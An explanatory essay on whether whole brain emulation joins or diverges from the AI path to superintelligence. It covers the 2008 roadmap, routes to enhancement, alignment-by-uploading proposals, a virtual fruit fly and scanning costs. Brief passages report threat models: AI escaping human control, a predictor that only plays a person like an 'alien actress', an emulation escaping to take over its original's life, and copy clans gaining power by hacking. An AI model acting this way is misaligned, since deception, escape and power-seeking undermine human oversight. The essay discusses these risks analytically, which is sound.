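# Whole brain emulation and AI risk: does uploading join the human and AI paths or add a separate danger?

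## What is whole brain emulation, and how could it make people smarter?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to copy a particular brain into software. Technicians would scan the brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a program that reproduces its structure and activity closely enough to behave as that brain would have, over years as well as minutes. The process is often called "uploading", and the running program an "emulation" or "upload". Nobody has done this for a human being. The idea interests people who worry about artificial intelligence because software can be copied, sped up and edited, so an uploaded person might become far more capable than the original person.

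The modern discussion goes back to a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held in May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned its results into a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. Others, including the economist Robin Hanson in 1994, had already written about what copyable minds would do to society. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside economics, ethics and personal identity to focus on what someone would have to build and which assumptions might prove false. Their roadmap is still the reference point, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) adopted its central definition when they surveyed the field in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

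### What counts as an emulation

That definition separates emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the outward behaviour of a system, while an emulation matches the behaviour by reproducing the internal causes of it. Sandberg and Bostrom make the difference exact in a footnote. Treat the brain as a state x that changes from one instant to the next by a rule f, under inputs I, and that produces outputs O by a rule g:

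x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Read strictly, this definition probably excludes brains, because they probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which a tiny initial difference grows until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that the emulation does something the original might well have done.

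Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a chatbot trained on someone's diary. The program learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the author's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, grants that a language model imitates a person better the more of that person's writing and speech it has. Even with more data, the model would still be a simulation, because it works by predicting the next word.

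A brain-computer interface connects a living brain to a machine without copying the person. Neuralink's implant, for example, has 1,024 electrodes and, by Schons' figures, picks up signals from between 300 and 1,200 neurons. Brain-inspired AI (called "neuromorphic" in older texts) borrows a mechanism from neuroscience, such as a learning rule or a circuit layout, but doesn't copy a particular person either. A partial brain emulation is closer to whole brain emulation. It is a working model of, say, one retina, built from scans of an actual retina.

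Emulation can also succeed to different degrees. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between an emulation that behaves like a generic human, one that keeps most of the memories and skills of the person scanned, and one that could do that person's job. They list two further achievements, an emulation that is conscious and one that is the same person as the original, but choose not to examine either because nobody knows how to test for them. Arguments about how to treat an emulation need an answer about consciousness, but arguments about power and safety can proceed without one because they depend mostly on what the emulation would do.

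### The three things someone would have to build

A neuron is a nerve cell that fires a brief electrical pulse when the signals it receives from other neurons add up to a threshold. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A synapse is a junction where one neuron influences the next, usually across a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres that chemical messengers cross. A connectome is the full map of neurons and synapses in a brain.

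Emulation first requires making that map. Laboratory staff preserve the brain with chemicals, remove it, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct the places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. The thinnest nerve fibres are around 50 nanometres across, which is why the 2007 workshop settled on a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

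All current methods of scanning at this resolution destroy the brain, so a person who uploaded this way could not return to their biological body. Sandberg and Bostrom consider scanning just after death, or from frozen tissue, and think that scanning a living brain without harming it would be much harder. The scan also misses ongoing brain activity, so the emulation would probably wake without its most recent memories. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that more would be lost, since people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity had stopped.

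The second requirement is a record of how the neurons behave. A connectome shows which neurons connect to which, but electron microscopy reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires. Researchers therefore record activity in living brains, using electrodes or microscopes that pick up fluorescent markers as neurons fire. They also switch chosen neurons on and off to see what follows. They use the recordings to set the numbers in the model and, later, to check its predictions.

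The three capabilities in the 2008 roadmap were scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. The roadmap left open how much of a neuron's function could be inferred from its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues call that inference unsolved and treat recording neural activity as a separate capability. But they also expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. A human emulation would then still depend on inferring function from structure. Researchers would have to learn how structure predicts function in flies and fish, and trust that the same rule holds for a human scan.

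The third part is the running model, connected to a body. The simplest models treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires. Richer ones divide it into compartments and track the ion channels in each. Schons estimates that a single neuron can then have 50,000 adjustable numbers. The body may be a robot or a simulated body in a virtual world. The brain model sends out motor signals, the body moves, and the model receives sights, sounds and touch in return. This feedback matters because people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days.

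Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how it produces intelligence. A complete inventory of the brain's parts, plus the rules by which they interact, should be enough. This is the main attraction of the approach, but it depends on another assumption, which they call scale separation. At some level of detail, the finer workings must stop mattering, so that, for instance, a simplified synapse with the right effect on signals can replace the full chemistry. If the brain has no such level, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll, most workshop participants placed the level somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells, but this was only an informed guess.

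### Why a frozen emulation could react but not learn

A wiring map shows a brain at one moment. Update rules describe how neurons and their connections change over time. These changes happen at very different speeds. Repeated firing weakens or strengthens a synapse for a fraction of a second. Longer-lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours, the small spines that carry many synapses can appear and disappear within days, and whole branches of a neuron grow and retract over months.

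An emulation without the lasting changes would be frozen. It could still hear a question and answer in character, because activity would flow through the old connections. It might even keep the question in mind for a while, since working memory may be just continuing activity. Once that activity died down, the emulation would not remember the conversation.

Some definitions in the field do not exclude such a model. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a later edition of their survey, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) summarise a "minimal brain emulation" as one with nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types, at least point neurons and the right timing. That summary does not include learning, but *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay for general readers, lists activity-driven rewiring among the parts that any viable emulation must have.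 The stricter list is the relevant one for AI risk, because a mind that cannot retain its earlier work gains little from running a thousand times faster. Fidelity, meaning how closely the copy matches the original, therefore has to be specified over a period of time. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a model meant to work for only a few days could probably ignore the growth of new neurons, but a model meant to last for years might not be able to.

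### Four routes to greater intelligence

When it first runs, a perfect emulation is exactly as intelligent as the person scanned. The philosopher David Chalmers made a related point in a talk reported by The New Atlantis, saying that brain emulation is not an "extendible method", meaning one that people can keep improving to produce ever more intelligence. Any gain has to come from what people do with the software afterwards. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes four possibilities.

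The simplest improvement is to run the emulation faster. Speed-up is the number of hours an emulation experiences for each hour on the clock, so at a speed-up of 100, a year of thinking takes less than four days. This doesn't improve the thinking itself. If a person would fail to find a proof after a decade of effort, their emulation would fail too, only sooner. Early emulations may well run slower than a brain if computing power is short. Signal delays also limit speed. The fastest nerve fibres carry a signal across the brain in about a millisecond. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the computers running one emulation at normal speed could be that far apart. By the same arithmetic, they would have to fit within 300 metres at a speed-up of 1,000.

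Copying an emulation would be easier still, since one trained engineer could become a thousand without any more schooling. Shulman also suggests saving the emulation's state regularly, finding the moment when it worked best, and starting a fresh copy from that moment for every short task, then deleting the copy when the task is done. No copy would ever be tired or bored. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour, though it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds. A thousand copies might together achieve things that none could alone, as organisations of people do, but each copy would remain as intelligent as the original and presumably share its blind spots.

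Selection does change the individual mind. In Shulman's version, an experimenter teaches thousands or millions of copies by different methods, tests them all, uses the best performers as the template for the next generation and deletes the rest. As long as the copies differ only in their education, they can't improve beyond what education can do for that particular brain. That limit may be well above what the person ever reached, but it is still a human limit.

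Editing the brain model could make an emulation more intelligent. The changes might imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or altered genes, and Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* also includes newly designed mental modules and a modified motivational system. Shulman expects most such edits to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. Emulation is attractive because people could copy a brain without understanding it, but without that understanding they would not know which changes would improve it. They would have to find out by trial and error on something that may be a person. Copies could serve as test subjects, and running them fast would shorten each test, which makes the trials practical. Combined in this way, the four routes could plausibly lead to intelligence beyond the human range, though the trials could also change what the mind cares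 about.

### Where AI comes in

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as people across most mental work. Superintelligence is an intellect far beyond any person in nearly every field. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its makers, or humanity, intend. The worry about loss of control is that developers will build systems more capable than themselves before they know how to align them, and that people will then be unable to correct those systems or switch them off. In the worst case, humanity does not survive. Most of this worry concerns purpose-built AI, which developers design and train without copying a brain, as they do with today's large language models. But Shulman cites several writers who thought that quickly multiplying digital minds could also cause human extinction if nobody controlled them carefully.

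Sources differ on whether emulation joins the human path to greater intelligence with the AI path. The summary of Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists artificial intelligence and whole brain emulation as separate routes to superintelligence. *Everything and More*, a philosophical paper, opens by noting that people have proposed emulation as the most promising way to create human-level AI, which makes it part of the AI path. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) starts from human enhancement. He argues that people will probably have to give up their biological core to match nonbiological systems in the long run, and that the likely result is an enhanced nonbiological system.

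The other question is whether joining the paths would reduce the danger. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people pursue emulation in the hope that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. The Asimov Press essay says its author began with much the same motive but has become less certain of it because AI is moving so fast. The answer depends largely on what emulation is compared with. An emulation at least starts out with a human being's values, which is an advantage over a purpose-built AI of equal power. But if the alternative is that nobody can emulate brains at all, emulation adds another powerful kind of mind that someone would have to keep under control.

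## Are uploaded minds and AI systems the same kind of thing?

Some people who expect emulations to exist also expect them to turn into AI before long. A 2015 forum thread, *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, invited criticism of the hypothesis that anything close to a whole brain emulation would soon choose to become something else. The reasoning behind that expectation has four premises.

1. An emulation is software.
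2. People can copy software, restore it from a saved state, edit it and combine it with other software.
3. Somebody will make the changes that prove useful.
4. After enough changes, nothing will distinguish the emulation from an AI system.

If all of this holds, the human path to greater intelligence runs into the AI path.

An emulation is software by definition, provided emulation works at all. What people can do with that software is also a technical matter, but copying, restoring, editing and combining emulations differ greatly in difficulty. Copying an emulation or restoring it from a saved state takes no knowledge of how the brain works. Anyone with access can edit a number in the file, but finding a change that helps is hard. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program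 so tangled that altering one part disturbs the others. Experimenters would therefore depend on trial and error. Connecting an emulation to a language model is much like giving a person a computer, but joining two emulated brains into one would mean matching up neurons that are wired differently because the two people lived different lives, and there is no established way to do that.

Saved states also work against convergence. Salamon points out that Shulman's trick of restarting a copy from its most productive moment could also let a Big Brother fix a person's goals in a chosen arrangement. An owner could keep an emulation unchanged far more easily than a living brain.

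So the claim that somebody will make the useful changes is a prediction about behaviour, which the nature of software doesn't settle. Competition is the main reason to believe it. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that the work of making an emulation more efficient has to be done only once, however many copies run, so even expensive work pays off with enough copies. Salamon, drawing on an essay by Bostrom, worries about a longer process in which engineers learn to build job skills without the other traits that accompany them in people. Employers would then have little reason to pay for those traits.

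However, people often refuse changes that would make them more productive, and governments could forbid some of those changes. The prediction can hold even if many emulations refuse, because a few willing ones could copy themselves until they outnumbered the rest. But the reluctant ones would still exist, unchanged, so the argument supports the conclusion that some emulations would become AI, not that all of them would.

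Whether the last premise is true depends partly on technical facts and partly on what someone counts as distinctive. A thousand fast copies of an engineer are still human minds, so the premise can become true only if the mind itself is changed, not merely copied or sped up.

### One engineer along the range

Suppose technicians scan the brain of Ruth, a bridge engineer. Early in her career she approved a footbridge design in a hurry and the bridge failed, and she has never rushed an approval since. A client now wants a design approved by Friday, and she would refuse to do it.

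A faithful copy refuses for Ruth's reasons. It remembers the footbridge, and the memory produces the same dread through the same circuits. If the client argues well, it will change its mind about as readily as she would. It also learns as she does, so in a year it will be a person she might have become. Everything in it comes from her except the hardware and the virtual body.

Nobody is likely to build that copy from measurements alone. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) judge in their survey, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, that measuring the physiology of every cell and synapse in one brain is somewhere between impractical and impossible. They expect researchers to measure samples of many cell types instead, and to use machine learning to assign properties to the cells in the scan. This produces an estimate of what was in Ruth's head. The estimate may be wrong, since the link between a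 synapse's appearance and its strength varies a good deal, but its target is biological and researchers can check it against real tissue.

Engineers can also use machine learning to fill gaps more loosely, by adjusting the unknown numbers until the whole model performs well. Critics of emulation research argue that each gap filled this way weakens the case for expecting the model to have human values. Many settings will make a model competent, but only a few of them match Ruth, and engineers can test whether a model is useful much more easily than whether it matches her. The adjusted model therefore gains more ability than fidelity, and the people running the project may take its growing competence as a sign that they have captured the person.

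The damage would be worst in the update rules, the processes that let a brain learn. A model with Ruth's wiring and an artificial learning rule might match her for half a minute. It would refuse the client in the same words and for the same reasons. But each experience would then change the model according to a rule that engineers had chosen because it worked well for learning. After some years, the model could still remember Ruth's childhood but have drifted towards values that no human upbringing produces.

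This objection is strongest against models that engineers tune for overall performance, and weaker against a fitted value for one of a neuron's ion channels, where the error may be no larger than the brain's own noise. Engineers can also rule out many wrong settings by fitting a model to recordings of brain activity as well as to behaviour. People already tolerate some alteration, since someone who starts taking an antidepressant has slightly different brain chemistry but usually remains recognisably the same person. No human emulation exists to test, so nobody knows how much machine learning a copy could include before its values changed.

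Now suppose Ruth's employer distils the copy, training a smaller and cheaper network to reproduce its behaviour. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the network is a simulation rather than an emulation, because it matches what Ruth does without reproducing the causes. It would be a much better simulation than a chatbot trained on her diary, because the trainers can ask the full emulation about things she never wrote down, including the footbridge, and add the answers to the training data. They can also train the network on activity inside the emulated brain, which would preserve more of her than training on outward behaviour alone. But her caution carries over only as far as the training covered it. The distilled Ruth will probably refuse the Friday deadline, but in a situation that nobody thought to include, it may do something she never would.

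The employer might instead edit the full copy. Dread slows the work, so the employer weakens the connections that carry it. The edited Ruth still remembers the footbridge, but she approves the design by Thursday. Nearly all of her wiring is intact, yet on the one point that mattered to the public she has changed more than the distilled network, which contains none of her wiring. The number of parts that come from a person is therefore a poor guide to how much of her character survives. Salamon warns that once people start editing, "the brains can become inhuman fast".

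Brain-inspired AI is a different kind of thing from an uploaded mind. A developer might learn from many scans how the human cortex adjusts its connections, and build that rule into a new system. Mineault and colleagues favour this sort of selective borrowing, in which designers copy the robustness of human perception or the capacity for cooperation and try to leave out known human faults. The resulting system draws on features that humans share, rather than on anything particular to Ruth, even if her scan was one of those used.

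At most, a purpose-built AI would have some of her inspection reports among its training texts. It may also refuse the deadline, because its developers trained it to be careful about public safety. A client who saw only the refusals could not tell most of these systems apart, but they would later respond differently to a new kind of pressure.

### Approaching a person from the AI side

Developers could also reach the middle of this range from the other end, by adding brain data to ordinary AI methods. Mineault and colleagues describe an "embodied digital twin", a model of someone's neural activity, behaviour and body that doesn't try to copy the brain's circuits. To make one, researchers would first train a network to predict the next moment of brain activity and movement from the moments before, much as a language model predicts the next word. They would then connect the network to a virtual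 body in a simulated world and train it further on situations that the recordings cover poorly. Mineault and colleagues liken this to how developers turn a language model into a chatbot, first training it on a lot of data and then correcting its behaviour with examples and human feedback.

The work so far has been on animals. In one project that the survey describes, researchers trained a network to control a physically realistic model of a rat and imitate the movements of real rats. Activity inside the network came to resemble activity in the brain circuits that control movement in real rats. This gives some support to the hope that imitation can recover some inner workings, but the result concerns movement and leaves open whether the method would capture what an animal wants. Data is also scarce. Mineault and colleagues counted about 100,000 hours of neural recordings in free public archives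 and some 3.3 million neuron-hours of recordings from single neurons in animals. In one large archive, ten datasets, mostly from zebrafish and mice, supplied more than 94 per cent of the neuron-hours.

A digital twin uses much the same building blocks as a language model, so any claim that it would be safer has to rest on what the brain data adds. Mineault and colleagues suggest that only a small share of all possible intelligent systems behave in ways compatible with human life, and that training on neural activity and giving the system a body might narrow the search towards that share. A connectome, or models that capture cause and effect, might narrow it further. The researchers say these assumptions are difficult to evaluate. One reason for doubt is that recordings could constrain how a system sees and moves but barely constrain its goals.

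How researchers test a twin also affects whether it is a copy of a particular person. Brain activity, like weather, may be impossible to predict in detail over long periods, so Mineault and colleagues suggest testing the "neural climate" by checking whether a virtual animal behaves within the normal range for real ones. That test is sensible for a virtual beaver, but a twin of Ruth would pass it by behaving like a believable bridge engineer, even if it didn't behave like Ruth.

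The 2025 proposal *Alignment as uploading with more steps* considers how to align an AI with one particular person. It argues that alignment is possible in principle, because a fast emulation that cared about its original would be a more capable mind aligned with a less capable one. It also makes the stronger claim that, in practice, it is very difficult to build a smarter system aligned with a person unless the system contains an emulation of that person. An AI that watched someone to learn what they want would need an increasingly detailed model of them to predict their wishes in enough different situations, until the model amounted to an emulation. Aligning the AI would then be a slow way of uploading that person without a brain scanner.

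The practical plan is to train a network from scratch to predict what a person will do, using recordings from the person's brain to make prediction easier. If the recordings are up to date, the network can detect a decision the person has just made without learning how the person made it. Trainers would therefore supply older and older recordings as training went on, so that the network had to learn how the person reaches decisions. Under the plan, trainers should not start from a large existing model, because a network trained from scratch is less likely to begin far more intelligent than the person if the other precautions fail.

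The plan tries to address an objection from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that predicting Ruth is harder than being her, because a predictor must put odds on everything she might do, while Ruth only has to do one thing at a time. Training could therefore produce something cleverer than Ruth that merely plays her, which Yudkowsky compares to an alien actress. The brain recordings are meant to make prediction so easy that copying her becomes the simplest solution. According to a note added to the proposal, the biggest obstacle is getting the network to learn about the person without also having to predict the outside world, which would take a very carefully constructed training environment.

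If an aligned AI must contain an emulation, the two paths join, but only for aligned AI. The evidence that it must is thin. The proposal acknowledges having no airtight mathematical argument either way, and it relies on other alignment plans being unconvincing. It also notes that highly selfless altruists may share goals without being copies of one another, which is a possible counterexample. By Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, a network that predicted all of Ruth's decisions would still be a simulation rather than an emulation unless its inner workings also matched hers. The brain recordings make a match more likely, but good predictions alone couldn't confirm it.

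### Why emulation might not last

Emulated people could remain thoroughly human and still end the age of emulation by building AGI. Salamon argues that whole brain emulation is "not a stable state", mainly because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. A world that starts with emulations therefore ends up with AGI, unless research somehow stops for good.

She gives other reasons that the situation would keep changing. Experimenters would try variations on emulated brains and spread the successful ones as fast as files can be copied. A "clan" made of many copies of one person might gain power through trade or hacking and use it to invent advanced AI. She doesn't consider today's society stable either. The stable outcomes she lists are human extinction, totalitarianism, and a controlled or uncontrolled "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of improvements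 that carries AI far beyond human ability. She therefore asks whether passing through a period of emulation makes the good outcomes more likely, and thinks it probably does.

Her main argument, about what emulations would build, gives a reason to expect that emulation would not replace purpose-built AI for long. But it doesn't imply that the emulated designers would themselves become AI, since Ruth's copy could help design an AGI without any change to its own wiring, just as an engineer with a biological brain could.

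The prediction that emulated researchers would speed up the arrival of AGI also depends on the order of events. If companies build AGI before anyone runs a human emulation, emulated researchers can't bring it forward, although they might still speed up work on its successors. The prediction also assumes that some of these researchers, or their employers, would want to build AGI. Emulations who thought it too dangerous could refuse, but to prevent AGI they would also have to stop every other group from building it.

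### What could keep them apart

An emulation starts as a copy of a particular person, however much it is edited later. Ruth's colleagues have watched her work under pressure for thirty years, and nobody has comparable evidence about a new AI system on its first day. Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI for this reason. But the evidence is about Ruth as she was, so it becomes a weaker guide to her emulation with every alteration. Even a change in speed alone may make it less useful, since Mineault and colleagues doubt that people could always reason about a simulated mind that runs much faster than theirs.

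An emulation would also inherit human motives, which distinguish it from purpose-built AI more than they make it safe. *3. Uploading*, part of a series of essays on AI and ethics, argues that uploads would not be aligned with humanity, or even with each other, because human beings aren't aligned with each other. Mineault and colleagues mention aggression and power-seeking among the traits that a copied brain might retain. An emulation could also have grievances. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes a hypothetical emulation that tries to escape and take over its original's life after the original forces it to work constantly for no reward. Developers of purpose-built AI can at least try to leave out resentment and the wish for rest, but an emulation would inherit both from the scanned brain, and removing them would mean editing the person.

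Personal identity is harder to settle. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that being the same person over time may only require psychological continuity, the close connection between earlier and later thoughts and memories. On that view, Ruth's faithful copy has a strong claim to be Ruth, which gradually weakens as people edit the copy. Kent is more cautious. He compares the question with fatherhood before anyone knew about DNA. If two men might have fathered a child, people could reasonably have said that the father was whoever took on the role and was accepted by the mother, and that there was no further fact to discover. Genetics then provided a further fact, and many people and legal systems came to care about it. A future science of consciousness might do the same for identity, and might imply that only one successor can be the original person, or that no program can. Even so, someone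 could seriously claim that Ruth's emulation is Ruth, which nobody would claim about a purpose-built AI that had read her reports.

The moral case depends on consciousness, which Kent also treats as an open question. If consciousness depends on how a mind is organised, a faithful emulation has a much stronger claim to moral concern than an AI with a different design, because it is organised like a human mind. If consciousness depends on living tissue, both may lack it, since they run on similar chips. Kent presumes that an emulation without consciousness would have no moral weight. Even with this uncertainty, the two cases differ, because Ruth had relatives, made promises and agreed to the scan on certain terms. People would have reasons to honour those terms whether or not the copy felt anything.

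### Three kinds of merger

Much of the disagreement about convergence arises because people use the word for three different events. Emulations and AI converge technically if developers build them from the same components, so that an inspector could no longer tell their internals apart. They converge economically if buyers treat them as substitutes, and legally if the same rules cover both.

Economic merger needs hardly any technical resemblance. If Ruth's faithful copy and a purpose-built engineering program both check bridge designs, they compete for the same contracts from the first day, however different they are inside. Price competition would then push the copy's owner to distil or edit it, so economic merger could later cause technical merger. Technical merger can also happen without economic merger. A digital twin of Ruth might share nearly all its components with a commercial AI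 product, but its only customer would be her family, who would not accept the product in its place.

The law could follow either line or neither. Legislators might treat every program as property, which would group emulations with AI by denying that they are people. They might extend some legal standing to both. Or they might recognise only programs with a documented history that leads back to a consenting person, and keep the categories apart long after engineers could no longer distinguish them. *3. Uploading* describes uploads as something between AIs and biological humans, and begins its discussion under the heading "One Upload, One Vote". This in-between status is awkward for voting. Kent expects that running many copies of one person would be cheaper than scanning many people, so giving each running copy a vote would favour whoever could afford the most computers.

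The three kinds of merger could also happen in an order that benefits owners. A company might sell the work of edited Ruths in competition with AI products while each Ruth is still legally a person. If a regulator then asks to examine how the copies make decisions, as it might with an AI product, the company can object that this would invade their privacy. If the copies are legally software instead, the company can inspect, alter and delete them as it likes, and still advertise to clients that a trustworthy human being checked the bridge.

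## How close is anyone to emulating a human brain, and will AI get there first?

The prediction that emulated researchers would bring AGI forward assumes that emulation comes first. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm, and optimistic forecasts put the first human emulation in the 2040s at the earliest. AI companies have far more money and staff than emulation researchers, and they don't need to slice and scan brains. AI will probably come first, but the size of the gap is hard to estimate because nobody yet understands the relevant biology and AI forecasts differ by decades.

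### Progress from worm to human

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed five species and found that progress falls away quickly as brains get larger.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Activity recordings | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons, for minutes at a time | Crawling in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Several whole-brain scans, with tracing unfinished in 2025 | About 80% of the brain | Single circuits, such as eye movement |
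| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Complete for a female brain and a male nervous system | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre, out of more than 400 | Up to a million neurons | Pieces of the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% | Tiny samples from patients | Whole-brain test runs with guessed wiring |

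Wiring maps are ahead of recordings because a laboratory can spend years imaging dead tissue, whereas it has to record activity in a living brain as fast as the neurons fire. The usual optical method tracks calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, and typically takes between 1 and 30 readings a second. That is too slow to separate the pulses of many neurons. No laboratory has captured every pulse from 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

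The fruit fly has the largest brain that anyone has mapped completely. Researchers published a map of a female brain in 2024 and a first account of the whole male central nervous system in 2025. Januszewski and Jain announced the male map on behalf of Google and its partners on 3 September 2026, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* gives a count of 166,000 neurons, which is higher than the table's figure because it includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. RedState's *Scientists Map the Male Fruit Fly Brain* (2026), a partisan site's summary of the scientific paper, reports that seven electron microscopes ran for over a year and that people spent the equivalent of 44 years correcting the tracing. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour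 per neuron, which fits the 20 to 30 minutes per fly neuron that Max Schons gives in his Asimov Press essay.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the 2025 survey led by Schons, identifies experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The worm is good evidence for this. According to the Asimov Press figures, a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as a worm has. If computing power had been the only obstacle, somebody could have emulated the worm decades ago.

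Researchers lack the right numbers to put into the equations. Many different sets of numbers usually fit a recording of normal activity, so researchers also need to switch neurons on and off and observe the effects. Ideally the activity and the wiring would come from the same animal. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus have recorded 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva during behavioural tasks and then scanned its brain. Schons reports that this took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019. The team expected to finish the wiring map in 2026.

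Critics of emulation often argue that if nobody can emulate the worm's 300 neurons forty years after its wiring was published in 1986, 86 billion are out of reach. Schons replies that the worm is harder to record than its size suggests. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. That explains the missing recordings, but even in the worm, the simplest brain on the list, a complete wiring map can also give the wrong answer about how signals travel. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons one at a time and measured how the signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

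### The virtual fly that Eon Systems built

In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, shared the company's video of a virtual fruit fly on X, where it attracted a lot of attention. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and starts to eat. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical note dated 10 March, presents the work as a first step towards showing how a brain model could control a virtual body.

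Most of the parts came from earlier research. Philip Shiu and colleagues had published the brain model in 2024. They used the female wiring map to build a network of about 140,000 neurons and about 50 million connections, using point neurons, the simplest kind of model neuron. Each neuron in the model excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to, depending on which chemical it is predicted to release. Eon added a published model of the fly's visual system and a published virtual body, NeuroMechFly, which has 87 joints and obeys simulated physics.

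The software passes information between the brain and the body every 15 milliseconds. When a leg touches virtual sugar, the software activates the taste neurons that would respond in a real fly, and activity spreads through the network. The software then reads a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two types steer the fly, another sets its forward speed, and a motor neuron for the mouthparts starts it feeding. The body moves, its surroundings change, and the cycle repeats. Virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, which activate the neurons that command grooming.

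Eon used separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, to turn each of the brain model's commands into leg movements. The company compares this to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it means realistic walking is no evidence that the brain model is accurate. Eon's engineers also chose by hand how strongly each brain signal should affect the body, so a convincing turn may partly reflect their choices. They call the visual input somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The grooming and feeding responses do depend on the wiring, but Shiu's model had already produced those without a body. According to the Asimov Press essay, his team had silenced most of that model's neurons to keep them from interfering with feeding.

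Neuroscientists have good reasons not to call this fly an upload, and Eon Systems concedes most of them. The virtual fly isn't a copy of one individual, because it combines one animal's wiring with a body based on a separate X-ray scan and a way of walking learned from recordings of flies. It largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states, so it can't remember where it found food, and hunger doesn't realistically change how it responds to sugar. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands out of a real fly's brain, and Eon uses only a handful. The company says the results don't prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does, and it describes the system as a platform for research and demonstration. Engineers can use it to test ways of connecting a brain model to a body, but it hasn't added to what is known about the rules by which a fly learns.

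Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 survey, which counts his brain model among the field's main achievements. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that he holds equity in Eon. This is a reason to want independent tests of the virtual fly, but not to doubt the brain model, which he published in a scientific journal.

### Obstacles at human scale

A human brain has about 30 million times the volume of a fruit fly's. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, gives rough estimates of what scanning a human brain would take. The author worked them out with extensive help from the AI model Claude, and some depend on equipment that doesn't exist yet.

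By one projection, 20 electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in about four years. Scaling up by volume gives around 190,000 microscope-years for a human brain, at a cost of about $100 billion. Expansion microscopy might be cheaper. It uses a gel to swell the tissue to about 20 times its original width, so that light microscopes can pick out synapses. Staining the swollen tissue can also show which receptors it contains, which electron microscopes mostly can't do. However, the most advanced version took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that pace, a human brain would need about 900,000 microscope-years.

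Faster optics could reduce this to 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to perhaps $4 billion. But those optics have so far worked only at a resolution too coarse for tracing neurons, so the low figure depends on combining two methods that now exist separately. Schons estimates about $100 billion for a first human wiring map by scaling up the expected cost for a mouse at current equipment prices and assuming that computers will do nearly all the proofreading.

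Correcting the software's tracing errors, known as proofreading, currently takes an enormous amount of labour. Proofreading a mouse neuron, which is much larger and more branched than a fly's, can take 40 hours or more. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts have fully corrected only 104 of about 16,000 neurons, spending more than 3.5 hours on each. Even at 3.5 hours per neuron, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, according to the memo. Google's tracing tool PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, by Schons's figures. If that held for an entire human brain, the remaining work would still occupy nearly two million people for a year.

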